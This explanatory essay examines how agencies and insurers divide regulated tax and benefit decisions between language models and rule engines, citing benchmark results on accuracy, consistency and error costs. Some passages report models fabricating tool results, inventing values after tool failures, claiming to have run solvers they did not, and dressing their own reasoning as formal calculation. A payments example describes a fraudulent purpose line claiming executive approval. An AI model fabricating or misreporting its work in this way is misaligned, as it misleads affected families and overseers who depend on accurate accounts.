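# Dividing authority between language models and rule engines in regulated decisions

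## What are the two systems, and what does it mean for one of them to decide?

A regulated decision is one that must follow published rules and that the person or firm it affects can challenge. Examples include tax assessments, benefit awards and refusals of insurance cover. Government agencies and insurers have long automated part of this work with rule engines, software that applies rules written in advance and always gives the same output for the same inputs. They can now also use large language models (or just "models"), which read and write text and whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules.

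Tax offices, benefits agencies, clinics and insurers are combining language models with rule engines. Often the model handles documents and conversation while the engine handles the rules, but other divisions are possible. Because the two systems go wrong in different ways, it matters which one makes each decision.

Suppose a state pays a monthly food allowance to any household whose income is at or below a limit. The limit is 1,600 dollars a month for one person, plus 550 dollars for each additional member. A household of three has a limit of 1,600 + 2 × 550 = 2,700 dollars. If it earns 620 dollars a week, its monthly income is 620 × 52 ÷ 12 = 2,686.67 dollars, so it qualifies by 13.33 dollars.

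### Rule engines

The simplest way to write an income limit for a computer is as an if-then rule, such as "if monthly income is at or below the limit, the household qualifies." A decision table puts the same rule in a grid, which officials often find easier to check.

| Household size | Qualifies if monthly income is no more than |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 2,150 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3,250 |

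A logic program states a conclusion and then the conditions that establish it:

> household H qualifies
> if H has n members
> and H has monthly income y
> and y is no more than 1,600 + 550 × (n − 1)

The best-known language for such programs is Prolog. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) explains how it runs. A programmer supplies rules and facts, and a user poses a goal, such as "this household qualifies". The engine then searches backwards from the goal, trying to prove each condition from the facts or from further rules. Formalisation means translating a legal or clinical text into any of these forms.

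An engine takes in the facts of a case only as a fact record, a fixed list of typed fields (amounts, dates, yes/no values). Nothing outside those fields, such as a surname or a moving cover letter, can affect the result. The engine can also keep a trace, a record of the rules that fired to reach a result and the inputs they used. For the household above, the trace would show size 3, limit 2,700, income 2,686.67, condition met. Anyone who disputes the outcome can find the line they object to in the trace.

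### Language models

A language model contains no such list of rules. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This makes it flexible enough to pull a weekly wage out of a rambling email or a payslip in a layout that no programmer foresaw.

It also makes the output variable. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet commercial services still give varying answers to identical questions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers group users' requests into batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as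 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Engineers can make the output at temperature 0 repeatable by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size, so repeatability can't be the whole difference between the two systems.

Unless someone takes steps to prevent it, a language model's answers to the same question can vary in their conclusions as well as their wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave the leading models of the time 500 questions distilled from real disputes. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes found for one party and sometimes for the other on the same question. Newer models also vary. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model over the same 50 court judgments agreed on the legal issues at 78.3% on F1, a standard measure of overlap, while two human experts agreed at 88.1%.

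Unlike a rule engine, which reads only defined inputs, a model can also be swayed by any text it is given, whether or not that text has authority. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports a test in which seven models saw written rules together with similar past cases and their recorded outcomes. In four of the models, approvals shifted towards the recorded outcomes. The researchers tried two instructions to stop this in one of the models, DeepSeek, and neither removed the effect.

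Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) measures how accurately language models answer questions about SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. The best model in October 2026 scored 76.93%, with web search and the chance to ask a simulated claimant follow-up questions. The benchmark's questions are much harder than checking one income against one limit, because SNAP rules differ from state to state and some answers depend on local office practice, but they are closer to what claimants ask.

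### Two ancestors

The idea of running a statute as a program is forty years old. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a student without expert legal help translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic in two months of 1983. The translation came to about 500 rules, of which about 150 ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The program worked backwards from a goal such as "Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984" and prompted the user for each missing fact. The user could type "why" to see which rule needed the answer, and "how" at the end to see the chain of rules behind the conclusion. Some of the Act's terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", are open-textured, meaning that applying them takes judgement. The team left these to the user, so the program could answer that Peter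 is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Similarly, where the Act gave the Secretary of State discretion to relax a time limit, the team wrote a second rule that applied only if the minister had decided to relax it.

Split-Up, which Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1995) presented nine years later in *The Split-Up System*, tried to automate the part that the British program had handed back. It predicted how Australian judges would divide a couple's property on divorce. Rules worked out which assets the court could divide. The statute lists factors for setting each spouse's percentage but does not give their weights, so the developers broke that question into 35 sub-tasks and gave 21 of them to neural networks (statistical pattern-learners, small forerunners of today's models) trained on 103 decided cases. *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* describes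 how the developers dealt with the networks' inability to give reasons for their outputs. They attached a ready-made argument to each sub-task, with reasons and a supporting statute or precedent, and the user saw the same kind of explanation whether a rule or a network had produced the answer. The explanation justified the output without recording how the network reached it. The developers defended this on the ground that judges, too, often decide first and find the rule afterwards. They compared the system with eight lawyers on three cases, and Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues (1999), in *A hybrid rule*, called the results favourable. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, also admit that some inferences were "quite at odds" with the lawyers', and mostly blame the small training set.

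### Repeatable is not the same as correct

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same output. People in this field often use the word as though it meant "reliable", and the British Nationality Act program shows why they shouldn't.

The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if the program fails to prove it. If nobody can identify a baby's parents, the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. It then counts that conclusion as showing the contrary and finds that the baby does not acquire citizenship. As Sergot and colleagues noted, this is the opposite of what the Act intends. The program would make this mistake for every such baby, and its trace would show no error. The team rewrote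 the rule so that the parents' status could defeat the claim only once both parents were known.

Models can also be consistently wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested them on rules with exceptions to exceptions. The paper comes from Aethis, a company that has its own rule engine to promote. In March 2026, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of seven scenarios it had failed, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April, most of those failures had disappeared under the same model name, with no announced change of version. Accuracy had improved, but anyone who had certified the system in March would have certified different behavior. Agreement between runs also proves little without an answer key. In one comparison on reading contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), 24 or 25 of 30 answers stayed the same across repeated runs, but three or four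 of those were wrong every time.

A decision can be repeatable and correct but still unlawful. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), California's counties must send a notice explaining the legal basis of every food-benefit decision. A correctly calculated refusal without that notice would break the rules. A decision would also be unlawful if it correctly applied a regulation that the agency had no power to make.

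### The steps of a decision

"Who decides?" is hard to answer about a whole case, because a case is a string of smaller jobs. The food allowance shows them.

| Step | In the food allowance |
| --- | --- |
| Gather evidence | Collect the application form and payslips |
| Establish facts | Three people live at the address; pay is 620 dollars a week |
| Apply open-textured terms | Is a cousin who sleeps there four nights a week part of the "household"? |
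| Apply rules | Select the limit for the household's size and the test that income must meet |
| Calculate | 2,686.67 dollars of income against a limit of 2,700 |
| Exercise discretion | Choose whether to accept a form that arrived late |
| Give notice | Tell the household the result, the reasons and how to appeal |
| Hear appeals | Look again at any of the steps above |

The order is less strict than it looks in a table. If there is doubt about the cousin, someone goes back for more evidence, and if wages change, the sequence starts again. The line between open-textured terms and discretion is also contested, and Stranieri and Zeleznikow count judicial discretion as a kind of open texture. It helps to keep the two separate when dividing work between machines and people, because an official who applies "household" is trying to get the meaning right, while an official with discretion may properly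 choose either way.

### Formal power and practical influence

In a combined system, the applicant from the household of three uploads a form and a payslip. The model reads them and fills in the fact record with a household size of 3, pay of 620.00 and a weekly pay period. This step is called extraction. The record then passes to the engine in a handoff, which is any point where one component's output becomes another's input. The engine converts the pay to a monthly figure, computes the limit, compares the two and returns "qualifies" with a trace. If the payslip had been illegible, the system could have stopped and passed the case to a person, which is called a referral. Jurayj and colleagues built a tax calculator this way. A model turns the description of a taxpayer into Prolog facts, and a solver applies tax rules that people translated by hand.

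The engine's "qualifies" is the binding decision here, meaning the output that takes legal or practical effect unless someone overturns it. In that formal sense the engine decides and the model does not. (What courts and statutes count as a decision is a separate question.)

A component's practical influence is how much the result would change if its output changed. If the model had misread the weekly pay as 624 dollars, the monthly figure would have been 2,704 dollars, and the engine would have refused the household despite applying the rule correctly. For a family of three on 300 dollars a week, the same mistake would not have changed the result. The model's influence therefore varies from case to case and is greatest near the limit, where nobody looking only at the trace would notice anything odd. An agency's safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably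 safe for a stated use) has to cover the model even when the engine makes the final decision.

A language model has more influence over a decision when the inputs it supplies call for judgement. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) modelled the Dutch rule that lets an insolvency practitioner undo a bankrupt's transactions. A rule engine written in Catala, a programming language for legislation, gives the final answer, but language models supply its yes/no inputs, including whether the debtor knew or ought to have known that creditors would lose out. Most of the argument in a contested case is likely to be about this knowledge requirement, and it was the one the system struggled with when tested on ten cases.

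A component with no formal power can still change outcomes by influencing the people who read its output. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question test on food-benefit rules. The researchers showed some of them chatbot suggestions whose accuracy had been fixed in advance. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time did 27 percentage points better. On easy questions, where caseworkers did best unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Although they had the final say, they accepted errors they would probably have avoided alone. They also rejected correct suggestions they needed. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%.

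## Is a rule engine still worth having when models are so capable?

A rule engine is expensive to build and maintain, because someone has to turn the law into code and keep the code current. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) says that companies have built only about a dozen engines for US income tax, whose federal and state rules fill more than 75,000 pages. If a model could read the rules and work out the answer by itself, an agency could skip that work.

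### One hundred tax cases

The most direct comparison comes from Jurayj and colleagues, who ran their tax calculator with and without the engine. They took their cases from SARA (the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a 2020 dataset based on nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. It contains 376 cases about invented taxpayers, of which 276 have yes/no answers. Jurayj and colleagues used only the other 100, which require calculating how much tax someone owes, partly because always guessing the same answer scores poorly on them. An answer had to match the true amount to the nearest dollar.

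The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the model read the law and the case and worked out the tax in prose. In the second, it translated both the law and the case into a Prolog program for the engine to run. In the third, it translated only the facts of the case, and the engine applied rules that people had already translated by hand. Models using the third method were also shown five similar cases with their correct translations. If a program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

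| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Break-even price (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | 299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Writes everything | 53 | 13 | 34 | 122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Writes only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | 15.78 |
| o3 | Answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | 6,431.84 |
| o3 | Writes everything | 75 | 15 | 10 | 47.43 |
| o3 | Writes only the facts | 81 | 13 | 6 | 60.26 |
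| GPT-4.1 | Answers directly | 48 | 52 | 0 | 532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Writes everything | 39 | 31 | 30 | 228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Writes only the facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | 247.99 |

Having an engine did not in itself make GPT-5 more accurate. When GPT-5 had to write everything for the engine, it got 23 fewer cases right than when it answered directly. It also got 11 fewer wrong, because many of its bad programs failed to run and produced no answer. For o3, writing everything raised the number of correct answers from 56 to 75.

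All three of these OpenAI models did best with the hand-written rules. GPT-4.1, the weakest of them at answering directly, rose from 48 correct answers to 87. Some of that gain may come from the five worked examples, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the rules. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with this method, falling from 74 correct answers to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that long chains of reasoning interfere with the simpler task of copying a translation style.

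SARA's answer key comes from running the hand-written rules on hand-translated facts. So when a model wrote only the facts and the answer was wrong, the error was in those facts.

### What the mistakes cost

The last column of the table answers a commercial question. Jurayj and colleagues imagine a company that files tax returns for a fixed fee and compensates its customers for errors. The break-even price is the average loss per case, and the loss on each case depends on what went wrong:

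- If the system overstates the tax, the loss is the full amount of the overstatement.
- If it understates the tax by more than 5,000 dollars or 10% of the true amount, whichever is larger, the loss is 20% of the shortfall. This is the US penalty for a "substantial understatement".
- If it gives no answer, the loss is 270 dollars, which is what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) says an average American spends on filing.
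- In all other cases the loss is zero.

If someone owes 20,000 dollars in tax, the penalty threshold is 5,000 dollars, because 10% of the tax is only 2,000. An answer of 14,000 costs 1,200 dollars in penalties, an answer of 16,000 costs nothing, and an answer of 24,000 costs 4,000 in overpaid tax.

By this measure, GPT-5 answering directly cost an average of 299.11 dollars per case, slightly worse than the 270 dollars for a system that refuses every case. With only 100 cases, though, the margin of error on the 299.11 is 288 dollars either way. With hand-written rules, GPT-5's average falls to 15.78 dollars, give or take about 10. The five unanswered cases account for 13.50 dollars of that average, so the nine wrong answers cost only 228 dollars in total, compared with 29,911 dollars for the 24 wrong answers GPT-5 gave directly. A few large errors can make up most of the cost, which is why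 GPT-4.1 costs so much more than GPT-5 with the hand-written rules despite getting one more case right.

Jurayj and colleagues' text attributes the 15.78 dollars to a stricter set-up that answers only when two attempts agree, but their table lists 15.78 dollars for a single attempt and 29.28 for two. Requiring a second attempt to agree reduced wrong answers from nine to six but raised unanswered cases from five to ten. The errors it removed had apparently cost nothing under the formula.

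They also asked GPT-5 directly twice and accepted only matching answers. Without any engine, this cut wrong answers from 24 to nine, the same number as with hand-written rules, while 73 answers were right. Checking a model against itself removes many errors but can leave expensive ones. These nine cost about $17,000, so the price was still $218.64.

The formula puts no cost on small understatements, although the taxpayer still owes the money. It also assumes that the IRS catches every large understatement and that nobody gets an overpayment back. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026), a test on Brazilian tax filings, handles detection better by multiplying the fine by the probability of an audit. Jurayj and colleagues also leave out the cost of running the models, which is under a dollar per question, and the labour of translating the statutes and example cases by hand, which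 is the main expense an agency would hope to avoid. A benefits agency would need an entirely different set of prices, since a wrongful refusal can leave a family without food money while it appeals.

### Newer models, and answers they may have seen before

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the SARA comparison with twelve models and also used its yes/no cases. On questions about the amount of tax, all twelve did better when they wrote the facts and an engine applied the hand-written rules. The gain was much larger for GPT-4o (from 10% to 82%) than for Gemini 3 Pro (from 81% to 88%). On the yes/no questions, all twelve did better without the engine. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% alone and 87% with it. Many of those questions need little or no arithmetic, so the engine contributes less, and the model can still mistranslate the case.

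SARA has been public for six years, so models may have seen its cases in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking the models to pick out the original wording of a case from several paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, which suggests that it had seen much of the dataset. The researchers then changed the amounts in both the rules and the cases so that remembered answers would no longer work. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy on the amount of tax fell from 58% to 50% when the models answered directly, and from 83% to 80% with hand-written rules. Part of the engine's advantage therefore appears only on unfamiliar cases, which are the kind an agency gets.

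Bock and colleagues tested models on something closer to a real tax return, using a benchmark of 51 invented but realistic federal returns for 2024. The models received all the taxpayer's information in labelled fields, so they had no documents to interpret. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in 32% of attempts. It got 81% of individual lines right, but one early mistake often made later lines wrong. Results also varied between runs of the same return.

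Some of the errors were tiny. For a single parent with 26,000 dollars of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the percentage rates and got 2,789 dollars. The IRS requires people with incomes under 100,000 dollars to use a printed table instead, which gives 2,792 dollars for all incomes between 26,000 and 26,050. When the scoring allowed differences of up to 5 dollars per line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 52%. Other errors were more serious, such as using the wrong poverty line to calculate a health insurance credit. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which makes a tax engine, and they took the benchmark's returns from that engine's tests, so the engine's implied score of 100% results from how they built the benchmark.

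Scores have risen a lot since then. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, sets a harder task on 2025 returns, in which the model has to fill in a workbook of forms and ask a simulated taxpayer for missing information. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of filings. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome of the return, with 81.8%. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a set of tax research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 87.97% on numbers and calculations in September 2026, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

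For benefits, the newest scores measure how well models advise claimants, not how well they calculate awards. In Vals AI's tests on food-assistance questions, models averaged 28% when they had to answer immediately, 33% with web search alone, and 53% when they could ask follow-up questions. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in finding out the claimant's circumstances, which must happen before a rule engine can run. Accuracy also dropped when a question combined several rules, such as those on household membership, deductions and state limits.

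### When the model writes the rules too

SARA has hand-written rules because researchers took the time to write them. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without them. It contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, and models either answered directly or wrote a complete Prolog program. The paper reports results for the hardest tasks, between 28 and 80 in each area. The table gives the scores of the best model in each area.

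| Area | Model | Answers directly | Writes a program | Writes a program after seeing examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax owed | o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Baggage fees | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Tax, yes/no | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Housing law, yes/no | GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Immigration appeals | GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

The figures for tax owed and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The rest are F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. Most have a margin of error of 10 points or more, so the difference on immigration appeals may well be due to chance. The difference on baggage fees is not due to chance, and it suggests that a program works well when the rules are numerical and the model has a good pattern to follow.

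Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases where three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In calculating tax owed, the most common error was using the wrong facts. In baggage fees, most programs had the right rule and facts but set up the arithmetic incorrectly. An engine can't catch any of these errors because it runs whatever program it receives. The models in the table all date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but a more capable model would also do better at answering directly.

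### The case for letting the model decide alone

One could accept all of this evidence and still argue against an engine, because most of the results are old. On SARA's questions about tax owed, direct accuracy rose from 10% with GPT-4o to 82% with GPT-5.1. On tax returns, the best unaided score rose from 32% in July 2025 to 66% in October 2026, when *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 with web search on returns for a later year. If an agency starts building an engine now, models might overtake the engine before it is finished. A model that gets a third of returns wrong isn't ready to decide anyone's tax, but it would be rash to base the case for engines on that error rate staying the same.

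Models can also write and run their own code, so they needn't do the arithmetic in prose. Han and colleagues had GPT-6 turn the tax forms and instructions into a program, and its first attempt got 95% of the test returns right. This is good evidence against writing rules by hand but weaker evidence against rule engines, because if the agency keeps that program, checks it and uses it for everyone, the program is a rule engine written by a model. If the model instead writes a new program for each case, two applicants in the same position may get different rules, and nobody will have reviewed either version. Someone also has to confirm that the code ran, because models sometimes report running a solver when they haven't.

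A better argument for the model is that it may catch cases no rule foresaw. Suppose the only earner in a household dies on the 12th of the month. The fact record for the food allowance has a field for weekly pay but none for pay that has stopped. The engine will multiply the pay on the last payslip as if the wages were still coming in, and may refuse a family with no income. A model reading the application could notice the problem.

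Theodoro and Theodoro tested how well an AI agent notices errors by planting them in Brazilian tax filings and describing some of them in unfamiliar words. The agent found 20 of the 45 reworded errors. A new rule written for the unfamiliar words found all 45, but somebody had to know those words before writing it. In an earlier version of the test, agents working alone did not beat the rules engine overall, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory because the agents could have read a file with information about the planted errors.

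So a model can be useful for spotting cases that don't fit the rules, but whoever makes the rules should decide how to handle them. If the model improvises an answer each time to whether a dead earner's last wages count as income, some bereaved families will get the allowance and others won't. The model could instead pass the case to an official, but then the family has to wait, and an agency with few staff may reasonably prefer a quick answer that is usually right. That is a reason for the agency to adopt a rule for such cases, which the engine can then apply.

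### What better accuracy would leave

If a model computed the food allowance correctly 99.9% of the time and a well-tested engine did no better, preventing errors would no longer be a reason to have the engine. The engine might lose its funding, but there would still be other reasons to have one.

One reason to keep a rule engine is that its decisions can be traced. Jurayj and colleagues point out that an engine's result is certain to have come from the steps in its program, while a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Human officials can't perfectly record their thinking either, and a claimant may be satisfied with reasons that stand up on their own, but an agency needs more than that when it finds a mistake. If someone typed 2,650 dollars instead of 2,700 as the income limit for a household of three, the agency can search its traces for every household of three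 that it refused with an income between the two figures, and pay them. If a model has occasionally misread the limit, the agency can't list the affected cases this way and may have to redo every case. The trace doesn't cover errors in the facts themselves, which need separate checks.

Equal treatment depends partly on accuracy. A model that was always right would treat like cases alike, at least where the rules allow only one answer. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still makes a thousand wrong decisions in a million, and who is affected may depend on how they phrased a letter. Making the model repeatable doesn't solve this, because it guarantees the same output only for identical text, and two families with the same income will not send identical applications. A rule engine gives them the same result if their fact records match. When the engine is wrong, it is wrong for everyone in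 that position, which can do more harm in total but is easier to find and fix.

Rules also change. If the allowance for each extra household member rises from 550 to 575 dollars on 1 October, a programmer changes one number in the rule engine and keeps the old version for claims that cover September. Before the change takes effect, the agency can run last year's cases through both versions and see exactly who gains. It could run the same test with a model, but some of the differences would come from variation in the model's output rather than from the new rule.

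A model may also fail to apply new text that it has been given. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed only the figures in SARA's rules and showed the models the new version, average direct accuracy on yes/no questions about amounts fell from 93% to 83%. With the updated rules in the engine, accuracy stayed at about 94%. Direct accuracy fell much less, from 58% to 56%, when the models had to state the tax owed, so better models may overcome the problem.

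Even then, an agency would want to control when its decisions change. Simpson, Kozak and Doake saw a model's answers change within weeks while its name stayed the same. An agency can avoid that by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, but it will have to repeat its tests whenever it switches to a better model. To run those tests, it needs to know the right answers. Bock and colleagues checked theirs with a rule engine, and DAPLab derived its answers from 3,142 executable rules, after an accountant had compared each rule with the official source.

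## Where can the handoff between model and engine be placed?

An agency that runs the food allowance could have a model supply the facts, suggest the outcome, talk to the applicant, apply the rules itself or explain the result. Each choice puts the handoff in a different place and leaves different mistakes unchecked. Most of the examples in the table come from TurboTax, a tax-preparation product from the American company Intuit, and Promise, a company that reviews benefit applications for US agencies.

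| Arrangement | What reaches the engine | What the engine guarantees | What it cannot see | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model fills the fact record | The facts of the case | The outcome follows from the rules and those facts | Whether the facts are true | TurboTax's automated data entry |
| The model proposes an outcome | A proposal and the facts needed to test it | No accepted outcome breaks a coded rule | Whether another permitted outcome would be better | A university admissions assistant (demonstration only) |
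| The model calls the engine during a conversation | Whatever the model sends | Each call returns the right result for its inputs | Whether the model makes the call and reports the result accurately | TurboTax inside ChatGPT and Claude |
| The model applies the rules and fixed code does the sums | Numbers to add and limits to look up | The arithmetic is right | Whether the model chose the right rule and the right numbers | Promise's benefits agent |
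| The engine decides and the model writes the notice | The facts of the case | The outcome and the trace follow from the rules and those facts | Whether the notice matches the trace | TurboTax's refund explanations |

### The model fills the fact record

The household of three went through this arrangement earlier, when the model read the payslip and the engine applied the rules.

Intuit says TurboTax's engine covers more than 15,000 federal and state forms. TurboTax (2026) says its AI automates data entry for 90% of tax forms by importing them directly from financial institutions, and can prepare 80% of a simple return before the customer starts. It doesn't say how much of this a language model does.

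The engine can advise a person who makes the binding decision. In a UK immigration pilot, language models draft the rules in advance, the engine built by Simpson and colleagues uses them to evaluate each case, and a solicitor decides.

Once the facts are in a record, the engine can reuse them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to combine models with rules, most of them drawn from applications of a rule engine called FrameX. It reports a test of this approach on 100 agreements spread over 376 documents. A model working alone, on a low reasoning setting, answered questions about single decisions correctly, but it gave an exact list for none of the six questions that asked for every agreement meeting some condition. When the model first extracted the facts and rules built the lists, all ten test questions were answered correctly. The extraction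 cost 43.6 cents, as much as putting about 36 questions to the model alone. Extraction is poor value for a single question, but a benefits agency uses the same facts to test eligibility, set the amount and recalculate when the rules change.

### The model proposes and the engine accepts or rejects

In this arrangement the model suggests an outcome. The engine either accepts it, or rejects it with a reason and lets the model try again.

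Having the engine check the model's proposal adds little for a simple eligibility test. To check the proposal "qualifies", the engine needs the household's income and size, which are enough for it to work out the answer itself. The arrangement is more useful where the rules set limits but leave several outcomes open. Suppose the agency has overpaid a family by 600 dollars and may take back no more than 40 dollars a month. The model reads the family's letter and proposes 50 dollars a month. The engine rejects this and returns the limit. The model then proposes 40, and the engine accepts. No accepted plan can exceed the limit, but the engine would also accept 40 dollars a month from a family that can barely afford 10.

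The engine's check on a model's proposal is only as independent as the facts it uses. If the model that proposes "qualifies" also supplies the income figure, one misread payslip makes both the proposal and the check wrong. The engine also has to test proposed refusals, or every wrongful refusal will get through.

Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate the arrangement with an assistant that tells a university applicant which documents a master's degree requires. The assistant may look up the requirements and reply, but if it proposes sending an admission offer, the rules block it. Handschuh and colleagues report only one run, so there are no error rates. They also cite a result from automated planning, where models alone produced workable plans about 12% of the time. When a reliable checker reported the faults back to them, the figure rose to 82% in one domain. That checker could recognise any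 faulty plan, which no engine can do for a rule that depends on "good cause".

A stricter version lets the model object but never approve. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a payments desk that can release, hold or block a payment. Rules check the limits and the blocked accounts, while a model reads the payment's purpose line, which might contain a claim that the chief executive has approved the transfer by phone and that nobody should call back. The strictest verdict applies, and the payment is held if the model fails to answer. This makes sense when a hold only delays the payment by a day but a fraud would lose the whole sum. Handschuh and colleagues advise against this design where the stricter outcome is itself harmful, such as when it delays a family's food money.

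### The model calls the engine during a conversation

TurboTax works this way inside ChatGPT and Claude. According to TurboTax's help page, ChatGPT asks a few questions about matters such as wages and dependants, and a widget then shows the estimated refund or tax owed. The page describes these estimates as "for reference only". Anthropic's *Intuit TurboTax* lists the tools available in Claude, including one called "tax_estimate".

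If the result were a binding decision, ordinary software should send the record to the engine once the fields are complete and the applicant has confirmed them, then store the result and display it. The model would still ask the questions and discuss the answer, but it couldn't skip the calculation or change the outcome. There is evidence of several things going wrong when a model calls the engine and delivers the answer itself.

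The model may never call the tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was told to call the verification tool before going on, but made up results without calling any tool.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents gave a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that received a clear error message reported the failure. Clearer error messages would therefore prevent much of this fabrication, but a program that issues no decision without a stored result prevents all of it.

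Even when the tool works, the right value may not reach the user. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with a chemistry simulator. When the agents saw a table of contents instead of the simulator's full report, they computed the correct value about as often but answered with it less often. In one example, the agent never opened the report. It found the value in another file, dropped some of the digits and based its answer on the shortened number. In the food allowance, shortening an income of $2,704 to $2,700 would turn a refusal into an award.

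*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) suggests that keeping the model in between to catch faulty results from the engine would be a weak safeguard. In its tests, 14 models received corrupted results from web search, a second model and a tool that runs code. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some gave up answers that they had got right without the tool. A model can still flag a strange result to staff, as long as it can't replace the result.

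The model can still call the engine to answer hypothetical questions, such as whether an extra shift would end an applicant's allowance. The software only has to label these answers as estimates and keep them separate from the record the applicant confirmed.

The engine can also run the conversation. Rules choose each question, and the model words it and judges whether the reply answers it. Handschuh and colleagues tried this on invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, and all 770 runs ended in the correct decision. A model with all the rules in its prompt did about as well up to 48 questions, but it got 39 of 60 runs right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. The rule-led design did worse than the model alone in a test with simulated callers to a medical helpline, where it was right in 243 of 280 runs, against 274 for the model. The researchers traced the errors to a single fault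 in how a model judged the callers' replies, and fixing it raised the score to 278.

### Scope laundering

A model may also present its own reasoning as the result of a formal calculation. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Know Your Limits* on 610 examples from non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage with a claim about it. The right answer is "entailed" if the claim must be true whenever the passage is, "contradicted" if the claim must be false whenever the passage is true, and "neutral" otherwise.

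This standard is stricter than ordinary legal reading. For example, one passage lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose, so the correct label is neutral. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and a logician settled the rest.

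In the main comparison, a model translated the passage and the claim into logical formulas. Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then classified the claim. Separately, the same model classified the claim by reasoning over the formulas itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for both methods and for models that read only the text.

| Model | Reads the text only | Reasons over the formulas | Z3 runs the formulas |
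| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas than when Z3 ran them, even though strict logic defined the right answers. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, more than DeepSeek or Llama scored with Z3. Z3 did worse because the models gave it flawed input. They left out assumptions or invented them, and some of their code didn't work. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's cases were still unusable. Claude had no unusable cases, so broken code can't explain why it scored 8.5 points lower with Z3.

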